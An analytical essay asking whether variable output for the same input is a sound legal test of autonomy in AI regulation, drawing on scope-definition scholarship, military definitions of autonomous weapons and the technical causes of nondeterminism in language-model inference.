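# Is Output Nondeterminism a Sound Test of Autonomy in AI Regulation?

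## What the question asks and how a legal test is judged

Output nondeterminism is the observed fact that a system can give different outputs for the same input. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) and some military bodies, including NATO, use it to distinguish autonomous systems from automated ones. In their view, an automated system gives the same output for a given input, or at least a predictable one, while an autonomous system may not. The distinction matters legally because some rules, such as the EU's AI Act, include a degree of autonomy in their description of what they cover. If variable output distinguished autonomous systems from automated ones, a legislature could use it to decide which systems to regulate. Whether that would work depends partly on what causes the variation, which is an engineering question, and partly on what one expects of a legal test.

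### What a scope test decides

A regulation must define what it applies to before it can set duties. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), later revised to cover the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act, the legal scholar Jonas Schuett divides scope into material (what the rule regulates), personal (whom), territorial (where) and temporal (when). A *scope test* is a yes-or-no criterion of material scope. A firm whose system falls outside the scope has no duties under the rule, not even a duty to document that the system is harmless. People therefore need to know in advance whether the rule applies to them. The EU's Court of Justice, as Schuett notes, requires that individuals can "ascertain unequivocally what their rights and obligations are". The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute violates due process if people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess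 at its meaning".

Grading is a separate step that determines how strict the duties are for a system already in scope, usually by sorting systems into risk tiers. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker et al., 2026) recommends that the statutory definition set only the outer boundary and that secondary instruments set the tiers, so that authorities can adjust them without amending the statute. A regulator can move a system out of a tier that is too lenient because it already knows about the system, but it may never hear of a system that the scope test left out. A property that is a poor test of scope can also be a good basis for grading. For example, highly variable output might be a sensible reason to require more testing of systems in scope, even if it is a bad way to decide which systems the law covers.

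*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies five mechanisms that existing laws use to define general-purpose AI: a written description, a numerical threshold such as the computing power used in training, the context of use, formal designation by a public authority, and the kind of content the system produces. None of the five is itself a test of whether the same input always produces the same output, though a written description could include one.

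### Six words and four candidate tests

The engineering terms have fairly settled meanings. ISO/IEC's *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020) defines a *deterministic* system as one that always produces the same outputs and final state from a given set of inputs and a given starting state. A pocket calculator is deterministic even though its recall key gives different results depending on the number in memory, because the memory is part of the starting state. A *stochastic* system uses chance, real or simulated, to choose among possible outputs, as a music player does on shuffle.

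*Nondeterministic* is the looser term. ISO/IEC apply it to any system that will not always give the same outputs from the same inputs and starting state. Users seldom see that state, however, and notice only that the same input produced two different answers. For example, a navigation app may offer two different routes to the airport an hour apart because the traffic data changed, even though nothing in the program is random. *Output nondeterminism* covers this case too, since it refers to what the user observes, whatever the cause. Alex's Notes, a reader's notes on Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, similarly record that an agent's environment can look nondeterministic merely because the agent sees only part of it.

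*Predictability* is how well a person with given knowledge can foresee what a system will do, so it depends on both the person and the system. An old car with a sticky clutch is predictable to its owner but not to a friend who borrows it.

The terms *automated* and *autonomous* are contested. Automation means that a machine carries out a task, and many definitions add that it follows rules fixed in advance. The defence analyst Paul Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, illustrates the usual scale from automated to autonomous with thermostats. A programmable thermostat is automated because it follows rules that someone has entered. A thermostat that learns the household's habits is autonomous for those who reserve the word for behaviour "not directly predictable from an inspection of its code". But Scharre finds that people use "autonomous" to describe two different things,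 the machine's relation to a human controller and the type of decision it takes over. In the first sense, even a simple thermostat is autonomous, since it goes on working when everyone has left the house. Any scope test also has to deal with his comparison of a land mine and a toaster, which both work by simple mechanical switches and run without a human once someone has set them, but pose very different risks.

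ISO/IEC defines autonomy in terms of control, as the ability to work for sustained periods without human intervention. Its glossary defines non-determinism separately, and neither entry refers to the other. *Autonomy*, an explainer from the University of Queensland's law school, goes further and argues that an autonomous system can't be defined by its technical features alone, because autonomy describes the system's relationship to its operator. Autonomy is also specific to a task (an autopilot may be able to hold a course but not land the aircraft) and a matter of degree. If that is right, variable output is not the same thing as autonomy, though it might still be a workable legal proxy for it. A legislature can give a word a special meaning, so what "autonomy" really means matters less here than which property identifies the systems a rule ought to cover.

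Four properties could serve as the legal test of autonomy. A rule based on output nondeterminism would cover a system if the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. Adaptivity is a system's capacity to change its own behaviour through experience once it is in use. Goal-directedness is how far a system's behaviour can be explained by its selection of means to reach an end. Human involvement is how far a person selects, approves, supervises or can stop a system's actions, and a rule based on it would apply where there is too little.

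Legislators have not kept these candidates separate. A US defence statute for fiscal year 2019, which Schuett quotes, combines three of the four in one definition. It counts a system as AI if it works in "varying and unpredictable circumstances" without much human supervision, or if it can learn from experience. A later item adds agents that achieve goals by planning and acting. The word "unpredictable" describes the system's circumstances, not its output.

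### The standards for a legal definition

Schuett derives six requirements for legal definitions from EU and US law. A definition should not be *over-inclusive*, covering cases that need no regulation given the rule's objective, or *under-inclusive*, leaving out cases that do. It must be precise enough to settle whether a particular case falls under it. It should be understandable, so that people without expert knowledge can in principle apply it, and practicable, so that they can do so with little effort and the information they normally have. It should also be flexible enough to accommodate technical progress. These requirements differ in legal force. Over-inclusion violates the EU principle of proportionality, and imprecision violates the EU principle of legal certainty or the US vagueness doctrine. A breach of such principles can make a rule void. Practicability and flexibility are only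 matters of good legislative practice.

Schuett argues that definitions of "AI" meet these requirements poorly. They cover game-playing programs that nobody needs to regulate. Some exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably identify pedestrians because it fails to achieve its goals, even though that is the car a regulator would most want to stop. Many replace one vague word with another, such as "intelligence" with "goal". He proposes dropping the term and defining the scope of regulation by the main causes of the risk: the technical approach, the application or the capability. He compares a virtual assistant that reminds its user of friends' birthdays with one that can buy products. Most definitions count both as AI, but only the second seems to call for consumer protection.

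In his own scoring of the remedy, all three kinds of definition do well on precision and practicability. On fit, only definitions by application avoid over-inclusion, and none of the three avoids under-inclusion. He therefore prefers to combine elements, as in a rule for facial recognition systems that police use and that developers built by supervised learning (training on labelled examples). This ought to lower expectations of the four candidates, since each is a single property.

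For ease of checking, Sun and colleagues ask that every element of a definition correspond to something observable or documentable, and that a non-specialist decision-maker be able to apply the text alone. Practice falls short of this standard. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026) describes a trial of a guide that helps practitioners classify their own systems under the EU AI Act. The results supported a complaint legal scholars had already made, that parts of the definition of "AI system" lack meaning and distinctiveness. Another difficulty was the phrase "safety component", which the Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation define differently, so someone who knows one definition can misclassify a system under the other without noticing.

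Schuett's list should include resistance to evasion, because evasion is a kind of under-inclusion that the regulated firm brings about itself. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) studies "avoision", conduct that keeps to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. It distinguishes between firms that escape a law's scope, firms that claim an exemption, and firms that move into a lighter category. Its example of escaping scope is seed producers who, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified organisms, used radiation and chemicals to produce crops with similar qualities that did not count as genetically modified. Its example of moving into a lighter category is Chrysler, which designed a 2001 car so that US environmental rules would class it as a light truck. Yew and colleagues expect AI firms to add "veneers", such as a human who signs off on the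 output or a layer of rule-based software on top of the model, and then to argue that the whole is no longer an AI system. They concede that little such conduct has been documented under the AI Act so far, so this is a forecast based on precedent. Compliance costs give firms a motive, with estimates as high as €400,000 for some systems. Any scope test should therefore be judged partly by how cheaply a firm can change the property being tested without changing the risk.

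The more precise a legal definition of AI is, the sooner it tends to become outdated. Matt O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, points to an influential OECD definition that mentioned systems making "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". Later programs that generate images and text arguably fell outside it, and an EU draft that borrowed the wording had to add "content". Sun and colleagues would guard against this by describing what a system does, not how it works. Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, are more pessimistic, arguing that nobody has produced a decent definition of robots or AI and that existing definitions have already applied to things they weren't written to cover. If the law must have definitions, they want them to be short-lived and written by regulators instead of legislators.

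### Spreadsheets in New York

The best-known example of over-inclusion comes from New York City. Local Law 49 of 2018 called for a task force on the automated decision systems that city agencies use, and defined these as "computerized implementations of algorithms" that serve to "make or assist in making decisions". The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) reported that it had trouble with this definition from its first meetings. Read literally, the definition could cover a clerk's use of a spreadsheet formula to add up figures, as well as sophisticated predictive models built with machine learning. Some members feared that a definition this broad would divert the city's attention from the tools the law was meant for. Others wanted to keep it broad in case a narrower one missed something important. After months of discussion they had not agreed on an alternative, and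 their diagram draws the outer edge of "automated decision system" as a dotted line. In effect, they gave up on the scope test and turned to criteria for ranking systems by priority, including complexity, the use of personal information and the size of the possible impact.

The definition may not have been the only problem. In *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council* (2019), two members complained that nearly a year after the members were appointed, the city had not identified a single system for them to examine. It later showed them four. Not everyone agreed that covering spreadsheets was a mistake, either. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* quotes another member, Meredith Whittaker, who argued that context and purpose should decide and that a spreadsheet could well qualify. The article gives the example of an Excel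 formula that weights the factors in eligibility for government benefits. O'Shaughnessy describes a similar real case from 2020, when British regulators used decades-old statistical methods to derive school exam grades from teacher assessments and historical data, and the outcry over bias ended in high-level resignations.

Whittaker seems to have the stronger argument. A spreadsheet can use the same summation formula to add up printer paper or a family's entitlement, but a city has reason to examine only the second use. Whether a definition is over-inclusive always depends on its objective, so one cannot judge it from the technology alone. The New York wording still fails as a scope test because it has no element that would separate the two spreadsheets.

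### Five cases

Abstract standards are easier to apply to particular systems. The five systems below differ in how they produce their output, what they can do to people, and where a person is involved in the process.

A tax agency runs a program that picks returns for audit by lottery. Every return in the pool has the same chance, and neither the staff nor the taxpayers can predict which ones it will pick. Human auditors then examine those returns.

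A benefits agency runs a program that compares two sets of records under a fixed rule, calculates what each recipient owes and posts a debt notice. The same records always lead to the same notice. No official looks at a notice before it goes out.

A military drone carries a deterministic planner, the part of its software that chooses its next action. Given the same sensor readings and stored data, the planner selects the same target and line of attack. Once an operator launches the drone into an area, it selects and strikes targets without further approval.

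A company gives a language-model agent access to a payment account and asks it to buy supplies. The agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take a series of actions towards a task. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. With sampling on, the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. With sampling off, it always picks the most probable one. The company runs the agent both ways, with the same model, tools and account balance.

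A housing office uses a chatbot, also with sampling on, to draft replies to tenants. A clerk reads each draft, can change it or throw it away, and must approve each reply before it reaches a tenant.

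## The case for variable output as the mark of autonomy

Cummings (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, gives the clearest statement of the view that variable output separates autonomous systems from automated ones. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, wrote the paper for Chatham House, a British policy institute. She defines an automated system as one in which a computer deterministically follows a "clear if–then–else, rule-based structure", so each input always leads to the same output unless something fails. An autonomous system reasons probabilistically, guessing at the best course of action from its sensor data. It may not do exactly the same thing each time it receives the same input, and she writes that such systems "will produce a range of behaviours".

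Cummings's main example is the driverless car. A drone can navigate using radar, GPS and maps of preferred routes, obstacles and no-fly zones. A car has to track every nearby vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian and estimate where each will be in a few seconds. It cannot compute all of this exactly in the time it has, so it picks the path that is probably best. Cummings thinks autonomy starts to be needed as uncertainty grows and the rules no longer cover every situation. A weapon that misidentifies what it detects can do far more harm than a thermostat that wrongly predicts when its owner will be home.

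The definition joins probabilistic reasoning and variable output, which can occur separately. A program can calculate probabilities and always take the most probable option, so the same data always produces the same choice. Cummings's claim is easier to defend if "input" means the situation as a person would describe it. A car that drives down the same street on two mornings receives slightly different camera images each time, so its estimates differ and it may brake at a different point. A passenger would see variable behaviour even if the car's software were deterministic.

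In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay for the magazine Technology and Society, Cummings no longer defines autonomy by whether a system can give different outputs for the same input. She now describes automated systems as those that follow "clear repeatable rules" and work from unambiguous sensor readings. Autonomous systems, in her account, have to interpret an unstructured world, come up with alternatives and "make decisions in the face of uncertainty". Many systems fall between the two. She considers the Global Hawk surveillance drone highly automated, with a low level of autonomy that it uses only when it loses contact with its operators and lands itself.

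Her other examples show how much the change of wording matters. She calls the Tomahawk cruise missile a hybrid of automated and autonomous technology, yet says it hits fixed, well-mapped targets more accurately than a pilot could. She describes the missile defence systems Patriot and Iron Dome as "primarily automated", although they can launch without waiting for a person. So under the 2019 definition, the uncertainty of a system's task makes it autonomous, and a partly autonomous system can still be very consistent. *Autonomy in Defence Systems*, military guidance from the Multinational Capability Development Campaign (MCDC), similarly places the unpredictability in the environment. It contrasts autonomy with automatic functioning, which needs fixed inputs, rules and defined outputs.

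### NATO, the UK and France

*A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects twelve definitions from states and international organisations. Only those of NATO, the UK and France use the word "predictable" or "unpredictable". Most of the others are based on the absence of human intervention.

NATO defines an automated system as one that responds to inputs and "follows a predetermined set of rules to provide a predictable outcome". It defines an autonomous system as one that decides and acts to achieve desired goals, within defined parameters, based on acquired knowledge and an evolving awareness of its situation. The autonomous system does this by "following an optimal but potentially unpredictable course of action".

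The word "potentially" weakens the contrast, because a perfectly predictable system could still qualify as autonomous. Some systems also fit neither category. The tax agency's audit lottery does not look autonomous, because it follows predetermined rules, but it is not automated either, because an automated system has to be predictable and nobody can predict which returns the lottery will pick. Taddeo and Blanchard object instead that the definition is too generic. It does not specify whether the "desired goals" are political, strategic or the system's own, or whether the awareness covers the immediate surroundings or the wider campaign.

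The UK set a much higher bar. In a 2016 contribution to UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, the British government described a weapon that would understand what a commander intends and why. The output of such a weapon "could, at times, be unpredictable", because it would not merely follow a pattern of rules within defined parameters. (NATO, by contrast, puts even its autonomous systems within defined parameters.)

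The lexicon of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018) is more precise about what is unpredictable. By its definitions, an automated system follows a predefined set of rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system understands "higher-level intent and direction" and can choose among courses of action without depending on human oversight. Its overall activity will be predictable, but its individual actions may not be.

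Critics objected mainly to the requirement of understanding. Taddeo and Blanchard point out that no current AI system has this capacity or is likely to acquire it soon, so the definition excludes the weapons that armed forces already have or are developing. A House of Lords committee found the UK out of step with its partners, who look at whether a human intervenes. The definition was also politically useful, because it let the ministry state in 2018 that it neither operated nor planned to develop lethal autonomous weapons, while accepting that Phalanx, a gun system that defends ships at close range, is "very highly automated". The campaign group Article 36 complained that such statements could look progressive without constraining what the UK builds.

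This criticism does not apply to unpredictability, which is only a possible consequence of autonomy in the British definition. A definition that dropped the requirement of understanding but kept unpredictable actions might well cover weapons now in service. But the ministry itself doubted that any definition could sharply separate autonomy from automation. In an annex to the same publication, it conceded that there is no agreed boundary between the two, because people use the terms subjectively and according to context.

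France's 2016 paper also describes weapons that "do not currently exist" and that would operate without any human supervision. Unlike NATO and the UK, France explains why such a weapon would be unpredictable. Battlefields, particularly in cities, are too complex and varied for programmers to write instructions for every scenario. A weapon that could operate there lawfully would therefore most likely have to learn for itself, and could select targets independently of the criteria its programmers had set. France concludes that the weapon would be unpredictable, as far as anyone can now foresee the technology.

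None of these definitions is law. The French paper was a non-binding contribution to a debate, and the UK has dropped its own definitions from its official vocabulary. The 2018 lexicon took both entries from the ministry's terminology publication. The 2023 edition of that publication, the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Terminology Supplement to NATOTerm*, has no entry for "automated system" or "autonomous system", and in it the ministry directs staff to use NATO-agreed terms instead of British equivalents wherever possible. A year earlier, Taddeo and Blanchard had criticised the UK for adopting NATO's definition without abandoning its own. NATO's wording may also change. In the glossary *AAP-06(2019)*, NATO warns that its agreed terminology "changes constantly" and refers readers to its NATOTerm database, so the pair of definitions above is safest to cite as the wording that Taddeo and Blanchard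 recorded in 2022.

### The Red Cross proposal

The closest thing to a legal rule based directly on this property is a proposal from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of armed conflict. In May 2021 it called on states to rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, "notably because of their indiscriminate effects". The ban would cover weapons designed or used in such a way that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained".

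The organisation repeats the call in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) and specifies that the human user must be able to foresee the weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". To do this, the user has to understand how the sensors work, what the weapon will treat as a target, and how it might malfunction. The ICRC thinks weapons that use machine learning, and certain swarms, are likely to fail this requirement.

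The ICRC's proposal, however, treats unpredictability as separate from autonomy. The ICRC calls a weapon autonomous if it selects and attacks targets without human intervention. It would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those designed or used to apply force against people, and restrict the rest. If every autonomous weapon were unpredictable by definition, the first ban would leave nothing to restrict. The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on these weapons drafted its *Rolling text* (2025) the same way, describing the weapons by the absence of human intervention and separately prohibiting their use if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of armed conflict requires.

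States have not agreed to make any of this binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a review conference in November 2026 failed to authorise treaty negotiations because major military powers, including the US and Russia, opposed them. The conference instead gave the expert group two more years to draft an instrument and left open whether it would be binding.

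### Three different claims

Each of these texts makes at least one of three claims about what distinguishes an autonomous system: the same input can give different outputs, the user cannot foresee the output, and the system does not follow preset rules. The table shows which text makes which claim.

| Text | Same input, different outputs | User cannot foresee the output | No preset rules |
|---|---|---|---|
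| Cummings, 2017 | Yes | Not stated | Yes |
| Cummings, 2019 | Not stated | Not part of the definition | Yes |
| NATO | Not stated | Potentially | Implied by the contrast with automated systems |
| UK, 2016 | Not stated | At times | Yes |
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2018 | Not stated | Individual actions only | Implied by the contrast with automated systems |
| France, 2016 | Not stated | Yes | Yes, for the choice of targets |
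| ICRC, 2021 | Not stated | Yes, as a ground for prohibition | Not stated |

Only Cummings's 2017 definition refers to output nondeterminism in the strict sense. The military bodies write about rules and what people can foresee, and deriving a test that compares repeated runs from these takes a further step.

That inference is unreliable because each property can occur without the others. Suppose a security firm programs a patrol drone to choose its route at random so that burglars can't learn it. The drone behaves differently every night, but it follows rules that a programmer wrote, and the guard knows it will never leave the grounds. By contrast, an image classifier that no longer learns follows rules that came from training, not from a programmer. Its user may not know which pictures it will get wrong, but it can give the same label to the same picture every time.

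### Testing

The claims need separate arguments, and the one for variation between runs is about testing. If a deterministic braking system brakes when an inspector gives it a set of sensor readings, it will brake whenever the same readings and internal state recur, unless the hardware fails. If the system does fail, an investigator can reproduce the failure by replaying the recorded data.

A stochastic braking system might pass a test on Monday and fail the same test on Tuesday, although nobody has changed anything. One pass shows that the system can brake in those conditions, but not that it will on the next run, so the inspector has to estimate a failure rate from many runs. After a crash, an investigator may replay the data and see the car stop perfectly. A legislature could reasonably put such a product in a separate legal category because its certificate offers so much less assurance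 than a deterministic system's.

In the 2019 essay, Cummings opposes a ban on autonomous weapons and argues instead for strict certification, with proof that a weapon identifies targets better than humans do in similar circumstances. She says nobody can yet supply that proof for dynamic targets, because the systems "rely on probabilistic reasoning" and engineers do not know how to test them for possible errors. Her example is an image-recognition algorithm shown a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine in unusual positions, such as a bus on its side.

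The example of the overturned bus supports a different claim from the one about repeated runs. Once trained, an algorithm of this kind can mislabel the same picture in the same way every time. Nobody knew in advance that it would mislabel this one, and running the test again would not have revealed that. The argument from repeated runs is sound, but it concerns only how much one can learn from a test on an input that somebody thought to try.

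### Responsibility

Foreseeability matters because people can only take responsibility for choices whose consequences they could have known something about. The ICRC develops this argument in detail for weapons. A soldier who fires an ordinary missile chooses the target and the moment, but the user of an autonomous weapon chooses neither, so the legal assessment has to take place when the user activates it. According to the ICRC, the user must then judge whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. Nobody can make that judgement about a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict, and the ICRC considers using one "tantamount to blind firing".

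The same reasoning applies outside war. A company that gives a language-model agent access to its payment account can set a spending limit or block certain sellers, but only if it has some idea what the agent might try to buy. If the agent does something nobody could have anticipated, the company will say it had no chance to prevent it, and the developer may say the same.

One answer is that someone who releases an unpredictable system can be blamed for releasing it. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons follows this logic, since it rules out the excuse that the result was a surprise. On this view, foreseeability is a condition for using a system lawfully and need not be part of the definition of "autonomous".

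It is also unclear how much foresight is enough. The ICRC argues that users could predict the behavior of some complex swarms only through probability distributions, and it doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects on that basis. But gunners already plan with estimates of how widely artillery shells scatter, so chance alone can't be the objection. The ICRC's concern is more persuasive if it means that the possible outcomes of a swarm attack are too varied, or too poorly known, for an estimate to be useful.

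The argument from responsibility also covers machines with no randomness, which is a problem for anyone who wants to test for variable output. In a working paper, the ICRC (2019) traced the unpredictable consequences of autonomous weapons to the user's uncertainty about the specific target and the timing of the attack. A land mine has a simple mechanism, but the soldier who lays it does not know who will step on it, or when. The ICRC's 2026 paper describes mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Foreseeability also depends on circumstances. A commander might foresee a weapon's effects in an empty stretch of sea but not in a city, so a regulator could not establish foreseeability by examining the device alone.

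### What an outsider can observe

Preset rules are valuable because somebody decided in advance what should happen in each kind of case, and other people can read that decision and object to it. Officials usually have trouble finding out whether a system follows such rules. The maker may treat the code as a trade secret, and a neural network contains millions of numerical settings that nobody can read as rules.

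Variable output is easier to check from outside than whether a system pursues a goal or whether the employee who supervises it is paying attention. Suppose an inspector submits one loan application to a bank's system twenty times and receives both approvals and refusals. If the system's stored data has not changed in the meantime, the inspector has learned, without the bank's code or the developer's cooperation, that no fixed rule leads from that application to a single answer. This ease of checking is the best practical argument for a test of variable output. The test meets the demand that every element of a legal definition should correspond to something observable, and an official could apply it without expert knowledge of AI.

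However, this evidence does not show whether a system follows rules that somebody wrote. A trained model can also give the same answer twenty times, and the audit lottery's results vary because its written rule is to draw at random. Taddeo and Blanchard would reject the distinction between preset rules and autonomy anyway. They count a system as autonomous if it can change its own internal state without another agent's direct intervention, and a system that runs on preset rules can do that.

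A defender of the test could reply that a legal proxy only has to be right most of the time. France's reasoning somewhat supports this, because it suggests that systems built for complicated surroundings will tend both to lack preset rules and to be hard to predict. But France does not address whether those systems would give different outputs for the same input. The proxy works only if that variation usually comes from the features that worry regulators, rather than from a setting an engineer can switch off.

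## Where variation in AI output comes from and how it can be removed

Engineers can turn off variation in an AI system's output only if it arises in a component with a setting that controls it. In a language model, much of the variation arises in such a component, the separate software that turns the model's scores into text. Some variation remains even with that setting off, because of the servers that run the model and the environment in which the system operates.

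### From scores to words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain the steps for managers and business students. The model reads all the text so far and gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, which usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

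p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / [exp(z(1) / T) + exp(z(2) / T) + … + exp(z(K) / T)]

Here z(i) is the score of token i, K is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature.

Suppose the purchasing agent is about to write either "buy" or "ask" (check with its user first), and all other tokens score too low to matter. "Buy" scores 2 and "ask" scores 1. At a temperature of 1, exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, so the probability of "buy" is 7.39 out of 10.11, or 73.1%. At 0.5, dividing by the temperature doubles the scores to 4 and 2, which widens the gap.

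| Temperature | Probability of "buy" | Probability of "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

At a temperature of exactly 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software usually bypasses it and takes the token with the highest score, which engineers call greedy decoding. Changing the temperature doesn't change the model's scores or anything it learned in training.

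With sampling on, the software draws a number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, a number below 0.731 produces "buy" and a higher one produces "ask", so a draw of 0.80 produces "ask". At a temperature of 0.5, the boundary rises to 0.881, and the same draw produces "buy".

The draw comes from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that calculates a random-looking sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model will write identical text if they start with the same text, settings and seed, and do their arithmetic identically. Both copies calculate the same probabilities and use the same draw, so they write the same first token. They then have the same text again, so every later token matches too. Hydari and Iqbal supply a short program that demonstrates this with two copies of GPT-2,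 a small older model, with sampling on throughout.

A system can therefore be both stochastic and perfectly repeatable. Such a system is even deterministic under ISO/IEC's definition, because the seed is part of its starting state.

How much the answers vary depends on the model as well as the temperature. When one answer scores far above the rest, sampling rarely picks anything else. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked various large language models (LLMs) each question from a multiple-choice general-knowledge test ten times. They counted a model as consistent on a question if it gave the same answer at least nine times. Llama-3-8B, a small model, was consistent on 53% of the questions at a temperature of 0.3 and on only 11% at 1.0. Llama 3.3 70B, which is almost nine times larger, went from 98% to 94%.

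So variable output does indicate how often a model has no option that is clearly the most likely. That seems unlikely to help a test of autonomy, because a company would sooner trust the larger model to work alone, and in these results the larger model's output varies less.

### Why output still varies at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw, but hosted models often still give different answers to the same prompt, partly because of how computers add numbers.

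Computers store most numbers to a limited number of significant digits and round after each step, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. If a machine that keeps three digits adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds that to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that is common for running language models. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives about 1.008, but adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1.

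A model's scores are sums of many products, so the order of addition can change them slightly. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most models, divide this work among many cores. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, the calculations a language model normally performs when it answers contain no step in which the order of addition depends on which core finishes first. The post rejects the usual explanation for why the order would differ between runs, which is that GPUs add the results in whatever order the cores finish. Its short test program multiplies the same two large tables of numbers on a GPU 1,000 times and checks that the result is identical every time.

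Thinking Machines Lab attributes the variation to batching instead. A server saves time by processing several users' requests together. When the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine the parts at the end, which changes the order of addition. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a user who sends the same question at noon and at midnight may get slightly different scores, even though the answer does not draw on anyone else's text. The server would produce exactly the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests, but a user who repeats a question does not reproduce the other requests.

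In the main experiment, the lab asked Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab replaced the low-level routines with batch-invariant ones, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

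Making output deterministic slows the model down. In a separate test on one GPU with a much smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts. The deterministic version took 55 seconds, or 42 after the lab improved one component, still 62% longer than the standard software. The lab had not tried hard to optimise it, and others have since reduced the slowdown. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) reports that the team behind SGLang, an open-source serving system, cut it to about 34%. Another project, LLM-42, enforces determinism only for requests that need it, so the slowdown is roughly proportional to their share of the traffic.

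### How large the numerical effect is

Yuan and colleagues also varied the hardware. They ran four models of seven or eight billion parameters with greedy decoding on twelve set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The most striking result came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning, on a mathematics competition. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups in bfloat16, compared with zero when using 32-bit numbers.

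The competition has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three answers. A larger set of mathematics problems gives firmer evidence: over 90% of the same model's answers in bfloat16 diverged at some point between set-ups, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit. Accuracy on that set varied by only about 1 point, so most of the divergence did not change whether the answer was right.

Yuan and colleagues traced the divergences to near-ties between candidate words. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, while on another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable word, so even that tiny lead changes the word chosen, and everything after it can change. Running the model entirely in 32 bits doubles memory use and running time. Storing it in 16 bits but calculating in 32 uses 34% less memory than the full 32-bit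 version, with under 3.4% of answers diverging.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how token probabilities changed when they ran test questions 50 times alongside varying batches of other questions, on three NVIDIA chips and one from Huawei. Probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 moved noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved. This pattern results from softmax, the function that converts the model's scores for tokens into probabilities. In a choice between two tokens, a shift of 0.1 in the gap between their scores raises a probability of 50% to 52.5%, but raises 99% only to 99.1%. The size of the effect was similar across chips, models from different companies, and versions of one model ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

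Fu and colleagues point out that the effect also matters when sampling is on, so a fixed seed guarantees the same text only if the arithmetic is fixed as well. In the example of "buy" and "ask", the boundary at a temperature of 1 is about 0.7311. If the seed produces a draw of 0.7310, a tiny change in the scores is enough to turn "buy" into "ask".

Yuan and colleagues found more variation with smaller batches, while Fu and colleagues found more with larger ones. They measured different things, since Yuan's team compared hardware set-ups and Fu's team changed the other questions in the batch on a single chip. Even so, a regulator could not yet specify a batch size that keeps variation low.

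### What a single fixed answer conceals

Even if variation can be removed with moderate overhead, *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that the law should not require its removal. The paper describes a language model as a probability distribution over possible answers, of which greedy decoding shows only one. A tester who sees a harmless answer at temperature 0 learns nothing about a dangerous answer that the model would give once in a thousand samples. The tester would need about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing such an answer at least once.

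They support the argument with tests on 17 mostly older models. One test measured how much of its accuracy a model keeps on reworded questions. Claude kept 85% to 91% with sampling, depending on the task, and 79% to 82% with greedy decoding. However, the sampled result is a majority vote over ten answers, while the greedy result is a single answer, so voting may account for much of the gain.

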